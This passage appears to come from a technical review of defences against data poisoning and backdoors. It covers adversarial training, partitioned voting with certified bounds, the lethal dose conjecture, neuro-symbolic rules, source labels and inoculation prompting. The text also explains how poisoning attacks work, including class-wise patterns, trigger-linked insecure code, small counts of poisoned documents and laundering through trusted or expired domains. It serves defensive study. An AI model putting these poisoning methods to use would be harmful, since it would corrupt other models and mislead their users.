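An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can alter every training image slightly and leave all the labels correct. Filtering out the poisoned images would then leave no training data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested six such attacks in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. One of the simplest gives each class its own faint random pattern and adds it to every image in that class. The pattern predicts the label perfectly during training, so the network learns it and largely ignores the objects. The network then does no better than guessing on ordinary images, which lack the pattern.

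One defence is adversarial training, which was designed against adversarial examples. Before each step, the training program searches for the change to each image, up to a maximum size ε, that raises the loss most. It then trains the network on the changed image with the original label. This trains the network to classify correctly every image within distance ε of each training image.

This helps because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one. The worst loss in that neighbourhood is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original. Averaging over all images gives

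average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss around the altered data

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, which is an upper bound on the clean loss. The proof requires the developer's perturbation limit ε to be at least as large as the attacker's, and the bound guarantees good accuracy only if training makes the worst-case loss low.

On CIFAR-10, the six attacks reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%. With adversarial training, accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 86.7%. Adding random noise to the images instead made little difference in most cases. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean data to 85.2%, so a developer who was never attacked would lose more than nine percentage points.

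The changes allowed in adversarial training also have to cover the features that the developer distrusts. In another experiment, each input was a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture, and either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Normally trained networks relied entirely on the digit and performed at chance when the researchers replaced it with a random one. An earlier attempt at adversarial training, which allowed small changes to the whole input, had failed to correct this. Tao and colleagues instead allowed very large changes to the digit and none to the picture, and one network then scored 91% even with random digits. This method requires the developer to know which feature is suspect, and a victim of poisoning usually doesn't. The proof also does not cover false labels, and Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger.

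### A trade-off between safety and fit

A related defence penalises sensitivity to the input. It squares the rate at which the loss changes with the input and adds the result, weighted by κ, to the training loss. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses this penalty in kernel ridge regression, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave like such a model under certain conditions.

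The theory assumes that all M poisoned examples lie at practically the same point, share one false label, and dominate the prediction for the triggered input. For a common measure of similarity, the poison then shifts the score by

shift = s × M/(c + M)

Here s is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, and c depends on how strongly the model is regularised. The shift grows in proportion to M at first and then levels off. The poison also makes the loss curve more sharply around the triggered input, which a detector might notice. The added curvature is approximately

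(r²/ℓ⁴) × shift²

where r is the distance from the triggered input to the poison, and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. If ℓ is 1 and r is 0.1, the similarity is 0.995, so the attack has almost its full effect, but the curvature is only a hundredth of the squared shift. As r approaches zero, the curvature disappears and the attack keeps working.

Granziol's proof that spectral detection cannot find such attacks applies to detectors that measure this curvature, but not to filters such as activation clustering, which look for the kind of tight group assumed in the theory.

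Granziol also proves that a larger κ always makes the model fit its training data less closely, which is the trade-off in the paper's title. The paper concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without reducing what a model can express, but the theorem covers only one penalty in one kind of model. Fitting the training data less closely also does not necessarily lower accuracy on new data.

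In the experiments, accuracy did fall. These results are for a 110-layer image network with 2% of the data poisoned:

| Penalty κ | 90 passes through the data: accuracy / attack success | 450 passes: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

The strongest penalty almost stopped the attack after 90 passes through the training data, but longer training restored most of the backdoor and raised accuracy by four points. The paper's description of its networks as immune to data poisoning is therefore too strong. Granziol recommends longer training because it improves the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the attack, but the improvement is small. Longer training raises accuracy by 1.4 points at an attack success rate of about 82% and not at all at about 71%.

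### Voting among separately trained models

The defences so far depend on how a network responds to poison, which is hard to predict. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the problem by assuming that a single poisoned example can take complete control of any network trained on it. They then make sure that each example reaches only one network among many:

1. Calculate a number from each training example by a fixed rule, called a hash. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
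2. Divide this number by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k separate parts.
3. Train one network on each part, using no data from the others.
4. To classify an input, let all k networks vote and choose the class with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting a poisoned example cannot move any other example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training. A part without poison then always produces the same network.

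Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted or deleted examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

When the runner-up would win a tie, n₂ + 1 replaces n₂ in the formula.

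Suppose 31 of 50 networks vote "frog", 12 vote "aeroplane" and seven vote for other classes. The gap is 19, so the formula gives 9. Nine inserted examples can at worst change the vote to 22 against 21, and "frog" still wins. Ten could make it 21 against 22, but only if the attacker placed each one in a different part whose network had voted "frog", and every one of those networks switched to "aeroplane". A real attack with ten examples may well fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the same vote is guaranteed to withstand only four altered examples.

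The developer does not need to know whether the data are clean. If the vote is 31 to 12 and the attacker inserted at most nine examples, training without them would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool networks trained without poisoned data.

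In 2020, Karmakar and colleagues described provably robust training of realistically large networks as an open challenge. Voting makes a guarantee possible for deep networks because the proof does not require analyzing how each network learns.

### The cost of small parts

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

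| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
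| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but leaves each network with less data. Digits can be learned from 20 to 50 examples, so a large number of parts works well. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts made the networks so inaccurate that their votes scattered and the gap between the top two classes shrank. As a result, the vote tolerated fewer poisoned examples, even with five times as many networks voting. With 1,000 parts, each network trained on about five pictures of each class, and the vote was wrong more often than right. Accuracy falls most on rare kinds of image, because an example that occurs only once can train only one network.

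Even the best result for CIFAR-10 is far from practical protection. The vote is 70% accurate, while a single network trained on all the data is over 90% accurate. Attackers in the experiments described earlier also often used 50 to 500 poisoned images. The certificate doesn't cover attacks of that size, though the vote may resist some of them.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi had all the networks share features learned from the full set of images without labels, and divided only the labels into parts. Each network can learn from a small share of the labels because good features greatly reduce the number of labelled examples it needs. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels. But the images have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who can alter them can poison the shared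 features (premise 5).

Later researchers improved the voting scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd networks. Each network still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the networks, but d times as many networks vote. A poisoned example now reaches a fixed combination of networks, some of which may not have voted for the winning class, so it is harder for an attacker to use every example only against networks that did. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, so that networks that first voted for another class also help decide between them. It works with both the original way of dividing the data and the 2022 one.

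### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison even the best defence can tolerate, based on how hard the task is to learn. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learner can classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and delete examples can reduce accuracy on that input to the level of guessing.

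A simple case is a task with 1,000 unrelated inputs, each with its own label to memorise. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples before it has probably seen a given input. In a dataset of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times, so an attacker needs on the order of 50 changes to replace its label. At the other extreme, a learner already has perfect features that sort the inputs into ten classes and only has to learn each class's name. It needs on the order of ten examples, and an attacker has to change roughly a tenth of the dataset to replace one class's name.

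Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for both kinds of task, and for classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. They also give a more general argument about two possible worlds in which the correct answer for an input differs, but the probability of any event differs by at most δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, while an attacker can make data from one look like data from the other by changing a share δ of it. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and the attacker can succeed by changing 1% of the dataset. They did not prove the conjecture in general.

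If it is true, voting among separately trained networks is close to the best possible defence. With n examples per part there are N/n networks, and the number of changes the vote tolerates is about

(winner's share of the votes − runner-up's share) × N/(2n)

For 50,000 images split into parts of 1,000 and a vote of 31 to 12, this is 0.38 × 25 = 9.5, in line with the earlier example. Any other defence would then have to learn from fewer examples to do better by more than a constant factor, although even a constant-factor improvement matters when the number is as small as nine.

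In practice, it helps to use networks that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained the voting networks with stronger data augmentation, which varies the training images at random. On CIFAR-10, the networks then reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts and the vote could tolerate roughly twice as many changes. On traffic signs, the number of tolerated changes more than tripled.

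An earlier defence, which classifies images by their nearest neighbours, looked like a counterexample because it tolerated much more poison than the voting scheme, at least when low accuracy was acceptable. It needed less data because it compared images using hand-designed features. When Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour method for the individual voters, the voting scheme became about as robust.

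### Exact certification of very small models

Voting protects a model by changing how it is trained. Other researchers try to prove how much poisoned data can affect a model trained in the ordinary way. Most of their methods track the range of possible weights during training, widening it at each step to account for every permitted attack. The resulting guarantee is valid, but the range often becomes too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

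*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how much damage a poisoning attack can do in the worst case. It writes the attack, every gradient step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker changes, and other variables stand for the altered data and the weights after each step. A solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage. Any solution it finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves guarantees that no attack the problem allows can do more damage. The worst case is known once the solver finds an attack that does as much damage as the limit permits.

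The method can describe networks with hidden layers, but the experiments used only a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. In one experiment, the researchers flipped labels in an artificial dataset of 100 points. The solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more flips, it still gave a valid but inexact limit. Earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy in these experiments, partly because they were designed for larger datasets.

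The guarantee also holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. Exact certification is therefore useful mainly for studying the worst attacks on tiny models and for checking how loose other guarantees are.

### Guarantees for language models

None of these papers certifies a pretrained language model. The limit from differential privacy applies to any model trained with enough noise, but for a language model it would be very weak. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for a simple backdoor, would no more than double the attack's chance of success, ε would have to be below about 0.0028. For ten documents, it would have to be below about 0.07.

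Voting would require at least 500 models to tolerate 250 inserted documents, even if all the models agreed. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The models would also have to vote on every token they write, and the token with the closest vote would limit how many inserted documents the whole passage could tolerate.

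In principle, though, a larger dataset could make voting more resistant to poisoning. If each part stays the same size, more data means more models, so 250 poisoned documents can change a smaller share of the votes. By contrast, extra clean data did little to protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained normally.

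## Adding an explicit rejection step to a model

Clipping and voting limit the effect of a poisoned example without deciding whether it is false. In a rejection step, the model or the program that trains it would make that decision by comparing each new example or answer with something trusted and refusing it if the two conflicted. Standard training has no such step (premise 1). What a rejection step could catch depends on what it uses for comparison. Researchers have tried logical rules and labels that record where each document came from, and have proposed using what the model has already learned.

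### Fixed rules

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network turns the input into concepts, such as the digit in a picture, and the rules derive the answer from those concepts. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rules protect such a model against backdoor attacks. It compared DeepProbLog, a popular neuro-symbolic system, with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing layers and training data but a trained final layer instead of rules.

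In the simplest task, the input is a picture x of a handwritten digit together with a known number c from 0 to 9, and the answer is their sum. The network gives each digit z a probability p(z | x). The rules then calculate the probability of each answer y:

P(y | x, c) = sum of p(z | x) over all digits z for which z + c = y

If c is 8, the probability of the answer 13 is the probability that the picture shows a 5. An answer that the rules cannot produce always has probability zero, whereas an ordinary network can learn to give any answer to any input.

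The other tasks were multiplying the digit by the known number, naming a garment that has to go with a second, known garment, and choosing driving actions for a traffic scene. The researchers used four kinds of trigger: a patch, a slight warping of the image, a change in its frequencies and a faint reflection. They tested each in a targeted version, meant to produce one chosen answer, and an untargeted version, meant to produce any wrong answer, for a total of eight backdoor settings. They poisoned 10% of the training examples, changing the picture and the final answer but never the known number, the known garment or the rules.

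### Answers that the rules exclude

Suppose the attacker wants the addition model to answer 0 whenever the trigger is present. If the known number is 3, the picture would have to show −3, which is not a digit, so the attack must fail however the trigger affects the network. If the known number is 0, the attack succeeds when the network classifies the triggered picture as a 0, because the rules then give 0 + 0 = 0. In the experiment, this attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs when the known number was 0 and on none otherwise.

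A target of 9 is possible with every known number c, because 9 − c is always a digit. But the network's only input is the picture, so the digit it outputs cannot depend on c. If the trigger always produces the same digit, the attack works for only one value of c in ten.

Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer y as the largest share of inputs on which a single concept would produce it:

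R(y) = largest value, over all concepts z, of P(z and c together give y)

The probability is over the known values c in the test data. Reachability is an upper limit on the attack success rate if the trigger produces the same concept in every input. In multiplication, a target of 0 has a reachability of 100%, because zero times anything is zero. A target of 13 has a reachability of 0%, because no two digits multiply to 13.

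These are the results for the patch trigger, averaged over five runs and counting only inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger:

| Task | Target answer | Reachability | Attack success: ordinary network | Attack success: DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 10.0% | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Addition | 13 | 10.5% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
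| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Clothing | Bag | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving | Stop | 100% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

DeepProbLog's attack success rates were all within about two percentage points of the reachability, so a developer can estimate the risk for each answer before training. The protection did not reduce accuracy in these tasks, but it depended on how much the rules excluded. The clothing rules rarely exclude bags, because bags go with nearly every other garment, and the driving rules allow "stop".

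Untargeted attacks were harder to block. On the addition task, the patch made DeepProbLog answer wrongly 92.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. With the warping trigger, DeepProbLog answered wrongly more often than the ordinary network (86.4% against 55.6%). The poisoned labels were one higher than the correct sums, so the model could fit them by classifying each triggered digit as the next one up, which breaks no rule of arithmetic. Multiplication was better protected, probably because no consistent misreading of the digits produces the required wrong products.

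The neural part still learns the trigger despite the rules. When Corallo and colleagues plotted DeepProbLog's learned representations, the triggered images formed a separate cluster with only 1% of the training data poisoned, earlier than in the ordinary network. The rules reject an impossible answer, but the poisoned example has already changed the features. A developer who reused the same network with other rules, or with none, could find that the backdoor worked.

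The attacker in these experiments could not poison labels for the intermediate concepts. Corallo and colleagues note that an attacker who could do so might bypass the rules with false concepts that are logically consistent. The approach also needs a task whose rules someone can write down, and few such rules exist for general text. It also needs a trusted part of the input, such as the known number, to narrow down the possible answers.

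Rules can also act during training. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, store two numbers for each statement, a lower limit L on how true it is and an upper limit U. If the evidence both supports and contradicts a statement, L can exceed U, and training adds the excess to the loss:

total loss = task loss + β × (sum of all amounts by which L exceeds U)

They did not test this on poisoned data, but one experiment is similar. Six AI agents, one of them a saboteur whose position kept drifting, negotiated a budget. The method identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs, while a language model reading the same transcripts identified it in three. The method looks for agents that contradict themselves, so it might miss a saboteur that told one consistent lie.

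### Labels for the source of the data

Language models usually train on text with no record of its origin. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, they must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial stylistic features, which an attacker can imitate. Labeling each document with its source would give the model better information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much such a label helps with low-quality data. They trained models on artificial biographies and calculated how many bits of knowledge the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, each repeated 100 times. The rest was junk, biographies of so many other people that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of up to 20. When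 every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, even though nobody told the model that the token marked useful text.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding domain names to ordinary training data in the same way. But the junk in their experiment did not contradict the useful biographies, so the result shows that a label can help a model learn more from good sources, not that it makes the model reject bad ones.

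Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's domain name before each document of real web text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 240 billion, with both averaging 56.7% on ten tests. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together rather than from the reputation of the source.

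Adding the labels to questions did affect the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia website's address in front of the question, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Invented addresses could also improve results.

Detailed labels seem to work better than coarse ones. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that placing detailed labels before documents let a model trained on 60 billion tokens perform as well as it normally would after 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that perplexity fell faster in training with full web addresses. Labeling sources only as trusted or untrusted may therefore not be enough, although a single token worked for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose useful and junk texts were completely separate.

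Training a model with labels can also make it perform worse when the labels are missing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages in which up to five labels specified the grammar of each sentence, then asked them to complete sentences without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, one trained with three labels 7% of the time, and one trained with all five never. With 25 symbols, all the models scored between 82% and 88%. The models trained with labels were worse at working out the grammar from a short text. People rarely attach a source to a short question, so a developer who trains a model with source labels would have to check for this problem.

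### Labelling data as false

A more direct approach is to label suspect documents as false. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that clearly stated their contents were untrue. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked, but training on them still increased the models' belief in the claims, though by less than usual.

Instructing the model during training to pretend that the claims were true did prevent the false belief. When the researchers removed the instruction afterwards, the model answered normally, presumably because it had learned to repeat the claims only when told to pretend.

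*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies a similar idea to backdoors. The training data paired prompts containing a trigger with insecure code, and other prompts with secure code. The researchers trained the model with an added instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token. When they removed the instruction after training, the trigger had much less effect. They did not need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned. But instructions that did not mention a trigger were ineffective, so the developer has to guess roughly what kind of attack to expect.

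### When a trusted source is poisoned

Source labels can help an attacker who gets false text into a trusted source, as reliability-tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images and text already treat some news brands as more credible than others, and warns that someone could exploit this to launder or suppress content.

A domain name identifies a website, but not the author of every text on it. If a model has learned to rely on text from a domain, anyone who buys that domain after it expires gains the same influence. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would carry the same label as the article above them. Advertisements are less of a problem, because Graf and colleagues found that the main content of advertisements does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. Separate labels for articles and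 comments might help, but the extraction software would have to preserve the distinction.

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. But because nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does after deployment. Like the arithmetic rules, a monitor could block a forbidden action even if the model has learned the backdoor. Removing the trigger from the input is less practical when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the agent needs.

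### Checking updates against earlier knowledge

The remaining option is to compare new data with what the model has already learned. Clemente and colleagues propose adding a classifier to training that would label each new statement as familiar, novel or conflicting before the model is updated. The training program could then skip familiar statements, train the model on novel ones and hold back conflicting ones until something resolves the conflict.

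The researchers tested the classifier and the damage that conflicting updates cause, but did not build the complete system. The damage is a good reason to build it. Two existing methods for editing facts in a model also performed worse when they made many edits. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, the models struggled to learn the contradictions and still lost unrelated knowledge.

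The best classifier made errors about 5% of the time on facts from GPT-2's original training. As a rough estimate of what such a check might achieve, suppose it had the same error rate on both true and false documents in a set of one million, 10,000 of which repeat a false claim about something the model knows. The check would hold back 9,500 of the false documents and let 500 through, but it would also wrongly hold back 49,500 of the others. An attacker who knew about the check could try to write documents that evade it.

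Losing 5% of the good data might be acceptable if the errors were random, but a conflict check would reject true corrections in particular. Clemente and colleagues give the example of Pluto, which astronomers no longer classify as a planet. For a model trained on older books, a conflict check would treat this change like any other contradiction. It would do the same with revised medical guidelines, where rejecting the correction could be dangerous. They suggest that a model should keep both the old and the new fact with their historical context, as people do, but leave the method to future work. Until then, someone would have to review the conflicts or decide which sources may override the model.

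The check also cannot help when the model is first learning about a subject, because the model has no earlier knowledge for a false statement to contradict. Whatever the model learns first becomes the standard for judging later data. If an attacker publishes a false claim about a new company before accurate reports appear, the check could accept the claim and then reject the corrections. A developer could train the model on a small trusted dataset first, but the protection would depend on that dataset and cover only the subjects in it.

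Many poisoned examples would pass even a perfect check for contradictions. A document that links a new trigger to gibberish contradicts nothing the model has learned, so the check should classify it as novel. The check could work better against clean-label poison that a clean model assigns a low probability, but it would also reject some rare, correct examples.

### Rejection classes

A classifier can also have an extra output that means "reject". In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) added an eleventh class to a network for handwritten digits. They inverted the colours of 5% of the images and labelled those images as rejects. The network learned to reject every inverted image and no normal ones, and was 98.7% accurate on the images it accepted.

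This was an easy test, because inverted digits look very different from normal ones and the researchers told the network which training images to reject. A victim of poisoning has no such labels. The network without a rejection class was already 98.6% accurate, so there was also little damage to prevent. Filters that used confidence thresholds did much worse in the same paper. One rejected about 68% of all images, and only 7% of those it rejected were corrupted.

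*WisdomNet* (2026) creates the reject labels automatically. It trains an ordinary network, relabels the training examples that the network still gets wrong as rejects, and trains an extended network on them. In a small demonstration with two input numbers and 1,024 training examples, the resulting network made no wrong classifications. This method would probably relabel the wrong examples if the training data were poisoned. Once a network has fitted a poisoned example, its output matches the attacker's label, so the example no longer counts as an error. The method would instead reject correctly labelled but unusual examples that the network has not yet fitted.
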